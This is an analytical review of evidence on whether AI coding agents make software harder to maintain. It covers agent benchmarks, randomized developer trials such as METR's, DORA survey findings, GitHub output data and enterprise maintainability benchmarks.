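These results separate two kinds of burden that are usually both called "technical debt". One is messy code, which works but is hard to understand or change and needs refactoring. The other is an inherited regression, something that an earlier change broke and nobody repaired, which has to be found and fixed. Many of the failures in SWE-Maintain are not strictly regressions, because the feature never worked, but they burden the next agent in the same way.

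Agents rarely fixed these failures. When the starting code failed an earlier test, only 1.9% of attempts solved the new task and passed every earlier test. The agents had little chance to do better, since they couldn't see the tests and nobody told them that anything was wrong.

For the same reason, the 68% figure isn't an estimate of how often real projects are in this state. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, which a team would notice immediately. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched inputs, and in some of those the agent may only have chosen a different name from the one the tests expected. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. Agents still solved 4.4 points fewer new tasks when their starting code had only this kind of failure, so naming problems don't explain the whole effect.

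The closest equivalent in a real project is a bug that no test covers. Agents may leave more of these bugs than people do, since agents' merged pull requests needed fixes more often in the study described in the previous section. A team that catches such bugs before merging should avoid much of the effect that SWE-Maintain measures.

### Why the experiments disagree

CodeThread also required agent-written code to pass its tests, so inherited failures should have been rare. Yet agents' solve rate was still 5.5 points lower when they started from that code. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

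One difference is what the tests cover. SWE-Maintain checks the agent's code with tests for the specific changes the agent was asked to make. CodeThread relies on the benchmark's existing tests, which may barely exercise the rewritten functions. The 54 failures that the AI model traced to the first step are faults that the first set of tests missed and the second set caught. They are closer to inherited regressions than to problems caused by messy code. The human version had a net lead of 130 cases, so hidden faults could account for a substantial part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

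SWE-Maintain has an example of the same problem. Claude Code had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developers had defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one, and the agent's version counted as clean starting code under the benchmark's rule. But later code from the project's history relied on the developers' definitions, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version.

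The choice of models may matter as much. Within CodeThread, the gap ranged from zero for GPT-5 to 9.6 points for GLM 4.7, so testing only GPT-5 would have given the same result as Pan and colleagues got. SWE-Maintain used newer models, which may write code that is easier to extend, but neither experiment tested this by running an old and a new model on the same tasks.

Task size is another plausible reason. In SWE-Maintain, the developers' typical change was 17 lines in one file, in a project with a median of 1,744 lines of Python. Poor structure is unlikely to hinder such a small change to such a small program. In CodeThread, the second step on SWE-bench Pro involved an average of five files and eleven functions. The average drop across the four models was 6.7 points there, compared with 3.8 on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks are smaller. Refactoring tasks had the largest average drop of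 any type, 8.2 points, and SWE-Maintain leaves out pure refactoring.

Both experiments also discard many cases, which pushes their results in opposite directions. Only about a third of the starting points in SWE-Maintain passed all the earlier tests, and these came from easier sequences. When agents started from the developers' history, they fully solved 54.3% of the tasks in this group and 23.7% in the other. The finding of no disadvantage therefore applies to agent-written code that passed all the earlier tests, on easier sequences. The worst-structured code may well be in the group that failed, where the experiment can't separate the effect of poor structure from the effect of bugs.

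CodeThread discards some of the agents' best work. Most of its tasks are bug fixes, and it keeps an agent's rewrite of the buggy function only if the bug is still there. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the result but say the filter keeps a large majority of tasks. Judging by their published counts, it kept just over half for GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, the two models they ran on every task. SWE-Maintain also removed tasks that the agent's earlier code had already solved, but only 10.

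The two results therefore conflict less than they first appear to. The next agent probably loses little or nothing after a small change that passes thorough tests, but it seems to lose several points after larger changes with weaker tests, partly because of undiscovered bugs. Neither experiment provides good evidence that the roughly 10% rise in complexity after projects adopt agents makes the next task harder for an agent.

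Pan and colleagues go further and advise teams to protect later maintenance by keeping earlier tests passing, "not reviewing agent code for style or structural drift". The evidence for keeping tests passing is strong, but a sequence of three small changes is too short to show that structure doesn't matter. SlopCodeBench has longer sequences, in which structure gets visibly worse, but without a human-written version of the same program it can't show how much this hinders later changes. A better study would compare agent-written and human-written versions of a program over dozens of large changes, with both versions passing the same tests throughout.

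## Randomized trials with human developers

In a randomized trial, professional developers extended a stranger's code about as quickly whether or not the stranger had used AI to write it. The trial makes a very large slowdown unlikely, but it could easily have missed one of 20%, and the AI-assisted code was written with tools from late 2024, before agents were common. In another trial, developers who used AI learned less about the software library they were working with, an effect that complexity scores don't measure. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults.

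### What random assignment settles

The earlier comparisons of projects can't fully separate an agent's effect from a team's reasons for adopting it. In a randomized trial, chance decides which developers use AI, or which tasks they use it on, so with enough developers or tasks, the two groups should be alike in everything except AI use.

Most trials of coding tools only measure how long developers take to finish one task. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked developers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Nobody then had to change the server, so the result doesn't show whether the Copilot group's code was harder to work with. By this measure, the original delivery-fee function, which contains the heavy-parcel rule twice, would score better than the tidy version if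 it took a minute less to write.

Some trials instead count output, such as lines of code or pull requests, over several months. AI can raise those counts without getting more done, for example by writing the same feature in more lines.

### Experienced developers in early 2025

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by fixing the tasks before anyone knew whether AI could help with them. They ran the trial at METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The 16 participants had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

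Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, then forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. In total, the developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Change in task time when AI is allowed |
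|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterward | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken 48. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, which suggests they had knowledge of the project that the AI lacked. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code.

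The 19% figure is now mostly of historical interest, since the models are long out of date. A less famous result from the trial matters more for maintenance: developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work when they could use AI. Because they made the forecasts before the random assignment, this comparison adjusts for the size of the task. It can therefore detect whether people use more lines for the same job when they have AI, which Mao and colleagues' study of AI-written code on GitHub couldn't.

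The extra lines may include useful code such as tests, and developers gave mixed reports on whether AI led them to build more than they had planned. A few large tasks could also heavily influence the figure. The pull requests looked similar in quality with and without AI, and developers spent about as long revising them after review. But the trial ended when the work was finished, so it didn't measure how much maintenance the additional code needed later.

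### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

METR started a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the estimates in February:

| Developers | Change in task time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
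| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

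Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks. AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, an average saving of 26%. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some participants did unrelated work while an agent was running, or ran several agents at once, so they couldn't easily report how long each task took. Others were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

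METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of that increase. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives some support to the idea that the missing tasks matter. It estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

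Some participants told METR that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended on whether they had used AI. If so, comparing task times alone leaves out differences that could affect the next developer to work on the code.

METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI around March 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected a gap like this because people use AI for tasks that otherwise wouldn't be worth doing, such as building a nonessential dashboard. If the software from those tasks stays in use, somebody has to maintain it, which fits the first premise (that agents make codebases grow faster).

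The survey's numbers may be unreliable. Developers in the first trial had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, and METR's staff, who knew this, gave lower answers than any other group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

### A second developer takes over

Of these trials, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether AI makes software harder to maintain. It had two phases, with different participants in each. The 151 submitted solutions came mostly from professional developers, who worked between October 2024 and January 2025.

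All the developers worked on versions of the same program, a recipe website with about 2,000 lines of Java. The researchers had deliberately given it mediocre code and a small bug. In phase 1, developers fixed the bug and added a way to filter recipes by total preparation and cooking time. Borg and colleagues received 39 working solutions from developers who used AI and 37 from developers who didn't. GitHub Copilot was the most common AI tool, followed by ChatGPT and Cursor.

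In phase 2, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and added a filter for cost per serving, working without AI. Forty of them extended AI-assisted code, and 35 extended code written without AI.

The AI users in phase 1 had a median completion time 30.7% shorter than the other participants. This comparison wasn't randomized, because Borg and colleagues let people work the way they preferred. AI users also added a median of 123 lines, compared with 166 for the others. But their average was higher, at 643 lines compared with 216, because four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each. The largest solution had 10,788 added lines, roughly 90% of them comments, tests and a styling library. If AI bloats codebases, a few very large contributions may add more to the bloat than typical contributions do.

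Phase 2 found no statistically significant difference on any of its four main measures:

| Phase 2 result | AI-assisted starting code | Other starting code | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) |
| Average code quality, 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median share of lines that tests run | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) |
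| Average self-rated productivity, 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

The researchers measured code quality with CodeHealth, a score that falls when a file contains features such as long conditions or deep nesting. CodeHealth belongs to CodeScene, which employs Borg, and three of the other researchers work for a consultancy that offers AI-accelerated software delivery. The team registered its design in advance and published its data, which makes it harder for these commercial interests to affect the result.

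Borg and colleagues also analyzed the data with a model that adjusts for the first developer's Java skill and experience with AI. When a habitual AI user had written the starting code with AI, the final code scored 0.10 points higher on CodeHealth (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19). That is about half a standard deviation but small on a ten-point scale. Having an advanced Java programmer rather than a beginner write the starting code had a larger effect, 0.16 points.

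The results for specific code problems are more mixed than the averages. One method in the original program contained a long series of nested conditions, which 72% of AI users removed, compared with 46% of the others. But 23% of AI users introduced new duplicated code, compared with 11% of the others.

Some differences appeared only when a second developer extended the code. Developers made an already complex method worse in 55% of the extensions of AI-assisted code and 31% of the extensions of unassisted code. They also added long compound conditions in 18% of the extensions of AI-assisted code, compared with 3% of the others. This usually happened because the existing code checked the search term and the time limit together, and the second developer added the cost limit to the same condition. The trial stopped after one extension, so it can't show whether this kind of added complexity eventually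 slows developers down.

### How much a null result can exclude

The interval for completion time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, or roughly 52% faster to 22% slower than the 173-minute median for the other code. A 22% slowdown could cancel the time saved by using AI. If the first feature also took 173 minutes without AI, a 30.7% saving would be 53 minutes, and two later changes that each took 38 minutes longer would use up all of it. The best estimate is that AI-assisted code is easier to extend, but the evidence for that is just as weak.

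The adjusted model gives a similar range, estimating that extending a habitual AI user's code took 12.6% less time, with an interval from −45% to +33%. The model combines the data with an initial assumption about the likely effect. The probability that AI use in phase 1 made phase 2 faster is 76% under a neutral assumption but below 40% under a pessimistic one, so the data weren't strong enough to show whether AI use made phase 2 faster or slower.

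Borg and colleagues planned for 128 developers in phase 2 but got 75. With 75, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation, but only a 17% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. The 75 developers also started from only 51 different solutions, so some inherited the same program. Their results depend partly on how clear that program was and are not fully independent, so the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

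Much of the recorded time was not spent on the code changes. Many participants had to install tools or relearn Java, and one reported that the changes themselves probably took less than five minutes. If a developer spends two hours on setup and 40 minutes on the change, poor code that makes the change 25% slower raises the total by only 6%, from 160 minutes to 170. About half of the participants in the two phases also took breaks, and most of the times for those participants are their own estimates.

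Each second developer received a randomly assigned solution, but the use of AI to write those solutions was not randomized. The AI group in phase 1 had more Java beginners and fewer advanced Java programmers. If beginners write code that is harder to extend, this imbalance would make the study underestimate the benefit of AI. The study would underestimate the harm if enthusiastic AI users were better programmers in other ways. The adjusted model accounts for Java skill only to the extent that participants rated their own skill accurately.

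Only a third of the developers assigned to phase 2 submitted a working solution. If bad code made people give up, the trial would have lost the cases that matter most. Similar numbers of developers finished in both groups, which doesn't suggest that this happened.

A large maintenance penalty was also unlikely on this task because it involved a single small feature in a small program, and the starting code had already passed its tests. The recipe trial included neither the larger changes where Patel and colleagues saw agents struggle most nor a codebase that had grown for years.

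The trial gives even less evidence about agents. Nobody in phase 1 handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. One developer came closest by letting a tool called Cline do most of the work and steering it like a new colleague. That solution added 3,094 lines and had the best CodeHealth score and tests that ran 98% of the code, but no second developer submitted an extension of it.

### Understanding as a maintenance cost

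A function has the same complexity score no matter who edits it, but its author can usually change it faster than a stranger can. When a developer approves an agent's code without studying it, the team may have nobody with that advantage. The next person to change the code must first work out what it does and why, which takes time even if the code is well written. Borg and colleagues warn about this problem, which they call "cognitive debt", a term from research on people who wrote essays with ChatGPT.

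The trial couldn't measure whether using AI leaves developers knowing less about code they wrote themselves, because every developer in phase 2 was new to the code. A follow-up could test for this by asking the phase 1 developers to change their own code a few months later, and comparing those who had used AI with those who hadn't.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) provide indirect evidence from a randomized trial they ran at Anthropic. They recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to print a message every second while other functions ran. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

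The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic. The paper also gives the difference as 17%, although the 4.15 points it reports, out of 27, come to 15%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

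Results varied with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
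| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The two people who had the assistant write the code and then asked questions about it got the highest average score. This suggests that developers can let AI write the code and still understand it, if they spend a few more minutes on it. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable developers may have asked better questions.

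The trial did not directly measure maintenance, since nobody had to repair or extend anything. Participants took the quiz immediately after the tasks, and it tested their knowledge of Trio, not of a codebase. Developers who already know the language and its libraries have less learning to miss out on than developers who are new to them, but they could still fail to learn how a particular program works.

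Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because developers don't have to think as much about what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) similarly reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. But AI can also help people learn unfamiliar code. Several developers in the recipe trial used their assistants to learn the web framework, and two used them only for that and wrote the new code by hand.

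Records of how people use AI can't show whether these effects add up over years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that such records show the tasks people do with AI but not what they can do without it. The paper proposes linking these records, with people's consent, to independent tests of their skills, and randomly varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback.

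If an agent makes later changes correctly, it may not matter that nobody on the team understands the code. The harm from lost understanding also depends on how often the agent fails and a developer has to find the fault in code they have never studied. The AI users in Shen and Tamkin's trial had fallen furthest behind in debugging.

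## Delivery speed and stability in surveys and company data

In 2024 and 2025, Google's annual survey of software teams found that people who used AI more reported less stable releases. The surveys don't show why. A release can fail because the code is complex, because it contains too many changes, or because the team reviewed them too quickly. GitHub records show that developers who adopt AI tools write many times more code but publish only about 30% more releases.

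### What DORA measures

Google's research program DORA (short for DevOps Research and Assessment) grew out of surveys that began more than a decade ago. It studies deployments, in which a team puts a new version of its software into use. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) uses five measures in two groups:

| Group | Measure | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Lead time for changes | Time from committing a change to deploying it |
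| Throughput | Deployment frequency | Deployments in a given period |
| Throughput | Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover when a deployment goes wrong |
| Instability | Change fail rate | Share of deployments that need immediate repair or reversal |
| Instability | Rework rate | Share of deployments that are unplanned and respond to an incident |

These measures miss much of what makes code hard to maintain. Suppose a developer needs three days to understand a tangled function and ten minutes to change it. Lead time starts when the developer commits the change, so it excludes the three days. The team may deploy less often as a result, but DORA points out that bureaucracy or burnout can have the same effect.

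### How survey answers become an estimated effect

DORA relies on what people report, not on deployment logs. Nearly 5,000 technology workers answered its survey in June and July 2025. DORA measured AI adoption by asking how much people relied on AI at work, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve. People tended to answer all three questions similarly, so DORA combined the answers into one score.

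A statistical model then compares people who have different adoption scores but are otherwise similar in their traits, environment and work processes. The results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary. Suppose the average change fail rate were 10%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. An effect of 0.1 would mean that a person one standard deviation above average in AI adoption reports a rate of 10.8%. DORA's estimates are all small, at roughly 0.2 standard deviations or less.

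DORA now prefers to call these results comparisons, because a survey taken at one time can't establish what caused what. A team under pressure to ship may use more AI and also break more releases, which would make AI look worse than it is. The adoption score also includes trust in AI, which could make AI look better than it is. People whose AI-written code keeps failing will probably trust AI less and get lower adoption scores, so heavy adopters would look better by comparison.

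The survey also compares one person's use of AI with the stability of software that a whole team usually works on. That person's habits can explain only a little of the team's failure rate unless their colleagues use AI about as much.

### From 2024 to 2026

In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. The instability figure is a relative change, so a change fail rate of 10% would become about 10.7%, not 17.2%.

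In 2025, higher AI adoption now went with higher throughput, but still with more instability. DORA suggests that the tools had improved and people had learned where to use them. Its lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that he wasn't surprised to see throughput improve before stability, since teams are always under pressure to move faster. But DORA had redesigned its measure of AI adoption, which could explain part of the reversal. The two surveys also report results in different units, so they don't show whether the link with instability weakened.

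DORA found no evidence that instability did less harm where AI adoption was higher. It was testing the argument that instability matters less when AI helps teams repair failures quickly. Instability was still associated with worse product performance and more burnout.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) builds a financial model from the 2025 findings. It predicts a "J-curve", in which productivity dips while people learn the tools and later rises above its old level, and it treats the added instability as part of the temporary dip. The surveys found this instability two years running, but they didn't follow particular teams over time, so they don't establish that it is temporary.

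The model includes an "instability tax", with this example of its size:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments per year | 50 | 56 |
| Change fail rate | 5% | 6% |
| Failures per year | 2.5 | 3.36 |
| Cost at 4 hours each and $100,000 an hour | $1,000,000 | $1,344,000 |

The six additional deployments would account for $120,000 of the extra $344,000 even at the old failure rate, and the higher rate adds the other $224,000. These inputs are assumptions, not survey results. The tax is also small compared with the example's assumed $11.6 million in yearly benefits, which come mostly from developers' saved time.

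DORA's estimates don't show whether developers gain more time from AI than they lose to instability, because the estimates aren't in hours. DORA argues that developers must gain more, since AI adoption has a larger estimated effect on individual effectiveness than on instability. But a one-standard-deviation increase in effectiveness might save two hours a week, while the same increase in instability might take up five. The calculator also has no entry for code that becomes harder to change, although DORA warns elsewhere that generating more code without oversight can lead to long-term technical debt.

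The 2025 survey may be the last of its kind, since Google has decided to stop running it, a decision the technology journalist Jennifer Riggins discusses in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026). Riggins also notes that 61% of developers in the survey had never interacted with an AI agent, so its results mostly concern chatbots and code completion. Companies that sell engineering tools have more recent data. DX's *AI in engineering* (2026) reports that AI writes more than half of merged code by the second quarter of 2026 and lists failure rates among the emerging concerns.

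### Does AI amplify what is already there?

DORA's main conclusion is that AI magnifies "the strengths of high-performing organizations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones". If so, agents might help a team with tidy code and good tests but make things worse for a disorganized one, and an average across both would be a poor guide to the effect on either.

To test this, DORA looked for practices that change how AI adoption relates to outcomes such as team performance. It started with 15 candidates and found substantial evidence for seven, including working in small batches, committing code frequently and focusing on users. Higher AI adoption was associated with a large decrease in team performance where the focus on users was extremely weak, and with a small increase where it was extremely strong.

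That is also the only one of the seven practices whose absence made AI adoption look harmful. For most of the others, teams without the practice gained less or had no clear gain. One result goes against the slogan, since in organizations with good internal platforms (shared tools for building and deploying software), heavier AI users reported more friction in their work. The evidence that AI magnifies strengths is therefore better than the evidence that it magnifies dysfunction.

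None of the interactions that DORA reports for the seven practices involves instability. The results therefore don't show that small batches and frequent commits protect a team from AI-related failures, though it's reasonable to expect that they would.

Differences between companies seem large. The DORA report's foreword describes a pilot at Adidas in which teams with loosely coupled software, whose parts can change independently, gained 20% to 30% in productivity. Teams whose work was tightly tied to the company's central planning systems gained little or nothing. This suggests that the structure of existing code affects how much AI helps, though the productivity figure is based partly on commits and pull requests, which AI can inflate.

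Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, reports a finding from Laura Tacho of DX that some organizations have twice as many customer incidents as before and others half as many. This fits the amplifier idea but doesn't confirm it. Incidents are often rare, so a company could go from four in one quarter to two in the next by luck. A proper test would rate each organization's practices before it adopted AI and then see which organizations got worse.

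### What a failed release says about the code

The step from instability to maintenance burden is weak, because several different problems can produce the same failure rate. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month and deploys each one separately. Five are faulty when written, and review catches three, so two deployments fail. The table changes one thing at a time:

| Situation | Deployments | Failed deployments | Failure rate |
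|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Twice as many changes | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Ten changes in each deployment | 10 | 1.8 | 18% |
| Review catches two faults in five | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Complex code causes half as many faults again | 100 | 3 | 3% |

If a team goes from 100 changes a month to 200 and 2% of them still fail, its failures rise from two a month to four. If each takes a day to repair, the team loses four days a month instead of two, even if the code has become no more complex. DORA's change fail rate would show no decline in stability, because the share of changes that fail is the same.

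Some companies have reported large increases in merged changes. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that this growth led Spotify to review its quality controls and to change its testing and its ability to reverse bad deployments. Anthropic went from about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to a company post that Riggins quotes. To keep the number of failures constant, Anthropic would have had to cut its failure rate per change by more than 90%.

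Larger batches raise the deployment failure rate even when the code is no worse. If each change has a 2% chance of being faulty, a deployment of ten changes has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, chance of failing, because one faulty change is enough. DORA suspects that larger batches contribute to the instability because they are harder to review, which would combine two of the causes in the table.

The last two rows have identical results, so the failure rate doesn't show whether a team's problem is complex code, which it needs to simplify, or thin review, which requires more time for reviewers.

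In the 2025 survey, people with higher AI adoption reported more instability, yet they also rated the quality of their code higher, which hints that complex code isn't the main cause. But these ratings are opinions, and people can easily overlook problems that only appear when somebody has to change the code.

A failed deployment may also leave no lasting burden. If a team reverses a bad change within ten minutes, the codebase is the same as before. By contrast, a team could successfully deploy the delivery-fee function with its duplicated weight rule a hundred times before anyone had to edit it. In the earlier formula for maintenance cost, DORA's instability measures provide some information about the cost of regressions but very little about the average cost of a change.

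### Much more code, slightly more software

GitHub activity shows more directly what happens to the extra code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined public records for more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools. The data run from 2022 to 2026 and cover autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on a task alone.

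The economists matched each new user of a tool with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier and over the 12 weeks before it. They used the earlier year because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. They then compared how each developer's output changed.

This table gives the combined effect of adopting all three kinds of tool. The last column divides each figure by the growth in releases.

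| Output | Multiple of previous level | Multiple per release |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 13.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Commits | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Releases | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The gains shrink at nearly every step from writing code to publishing it. Agents that work alongside a developer, for example, raised lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%.

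Demirer and colleagues think human work is the bottleneck, since somebody still has to review the code and decide what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both count equally in production, the relationship is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

With human effort unchanged, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by only 26%. Even unlimited code could never raise it by more than that. (The equal weights are for illustration, but the limit on gains is a feature of the model.)

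Other explanations fit the same numbers. Agents may use more lines for the same feature, as developers did in METR's first trial. Developers may also lose some of the saved time to repairing or deciphering earlier AI-written code, which would support the fourth premise, that excess code makes later changes take more work. The study has no direct measure of software quality, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

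The last column of the table may explain DORA's results. If a release used to contain ten pull requests and now contains 19, each with a 2% chance of a serious fault, the share of releases with a serious fault rises from 18% to 32%, even though the individual pull requests are no worse. The comparison is rough because a GitHub release is a published version of a program, and many teams deploy without publishing one.

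The estimate for lines of code is far above the 28.6% increase that He and colleagues found in projects that adopted Cursor. The newer study follows developers across all their public projects, including new ones, and covers more capable agents. A comparison with the previous year also counts the effects of any other changes as effects of AI. Demirer and colleagues address this by checking that the matched developers had similar trends before adoption and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Neither check rules out the possibility that developers adopt an agent just as they start a large project.

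The first premise is that agents make codebases grow faster, but the 17-fold figure overstates that growth. It counts every line developers write, including any they soon delete, and those lines are spread over 50% more projects. Some of those projects will need little maintenance because hardly anyone uses them. The researchers found more new applications across four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. A growing share of new applications failed to reach even a modest audience.

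### Code inside large companies

Software Improvement Group gets its data from enterprise software, most of which the GitHub study leaves out. In its 2026 benchmark, the company estimated that AI wrote 1.9% of enterprise production code. It identifies that code with a classifier trained on more than 90 style features, such as line length and indentation. The classifier works on Java, C# and Python, and the company puts its accuracy above 95%.

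Even an accurate classifier can be misleading when AI code is rare. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of human code, people would have written about half of the code it flagged. If it missed some AI code, the true share would be higher, which the company considers likely.

This uncertainty also affects the finding that AI-written code is less maintainable, especially in large systems. The company compared code that looks AI-written with code that doesn't, using Java systems it analyzed in early 2026. The difference it found may not be due to AI itself, since people may have used AI for different kinds of work, and some older code has had years of cleanup.

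The company also rated three systems that developers built with agents. The two that agents wrote almost entirely, a C compiler and a program called FastRender, had maintainability scores that the company would normally expect from legacy software. OpenClaw, whose developers stayed more involved, scored much higher. The comparison covers only three programs, all different, so it's unclear how much of the gap was due to human involvement.

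However, poor maintainability is not new. In the same benchmark, 86% of code falls below the company's recommended rating. If AI wrote only about 2% of the code, people wrote nearly all of the code that falls short. The company sells the tool that produces these ratings, so it benefits when low ratings worry customers.

### Forecasts of maintenance budgets

*Vibe-coded software has caused a technical debt explosion* (Shepherd, 2026) reports on a recent survey by the software company Appian, in which 96% of respondents expect AI-built applications to increase their organization's technical debt. More than half expect that, within two years, deploying, supporting and maintaining these applications will take at least 20% of their innovation budget.

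The headline presents an expectation as something that has already happened. Nobody measured the debt or checked what the companies spent. Almost any new software adds some debt, so agreement that debt will increase is little evidence of how much it will increase. The 20% also includes deployment and support, which cost money even when the code is excellent, so a company that builds three times as many applications should expect to pay more to run them.

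Appian sells its own platform for building business applications, so it gains if customers distrust software built with general-purpose AI tools. That alone doesn't make the answers false, but the respondents were predicting costs up to two years ahead, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect even on work they had just finished.

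## Whether cheaper maintenance by agents offsets added complexity

Messy code makes a coding agent's work slightly more expensive, but the increase is far smaller than the savings from using an agent. In the best experiment, agents completed about the same share of tasks in clean and messy versions of a codebase, and used 7% to 8% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that AI companies charge for) in the clean one. Based on token spending alone, cleanup is worthwhile mainly where agents must repeatedly read very long files. The larger risks are expenses that token spending doesn't include, such as reviewers' time and outages.

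### The case against worrying

The strongest objection to the worry about complexity denies the fifth premise, that cheap agent labor doesn't cancel the cost. It has premises of its own:

1. Agents will do most of the later work on the code.
2. Messy code costs an agent little more to work on than clean code.
3. Any mess that remains will get cheaper to fix, because models keep improving.
4. An agent can replace code that is too tangled to fix.

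If all four are true, a codebase can become more complex every year while its owners spend less on maintaining it.

Schmitt, Sarkar and Trivedi, in *A cleaner codebase results in less token usage*, call the second premise the prevailing view. Duffield (2026), in *Negative-interest tech debt*, sets out the third. Technical debt normally gets harder to repay as new code comes to depend on a bad decision. But Duffield argues that if next year's model can undo that decision more easily than today's can, even with the new code on top, the interest rate is negative and a company should ship features and wait. Duffield also calls this a gamble, because nobody knows how fast models will improve. Graham, in *Stop worrying about technical debt*, draws on his experience of building rough first versions of two products. Other developers later rebuilt major parts of both, and he argues that AI now makes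 that cycle much cheaper.

The Phoenix Architecture's *The Death and Rebirth of Programming* (2025) goes furthest, treating code as something developers routinely replace instead of edit. The best evidence that this can work comes from Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun. The old version had 535,496 lines, and Sumner thought a small team would need a full year to rewrite it, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* About 64 copies of Claude did it in 11 days for roughly $165,000, and the new version fixes 128 bugs, according to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*.

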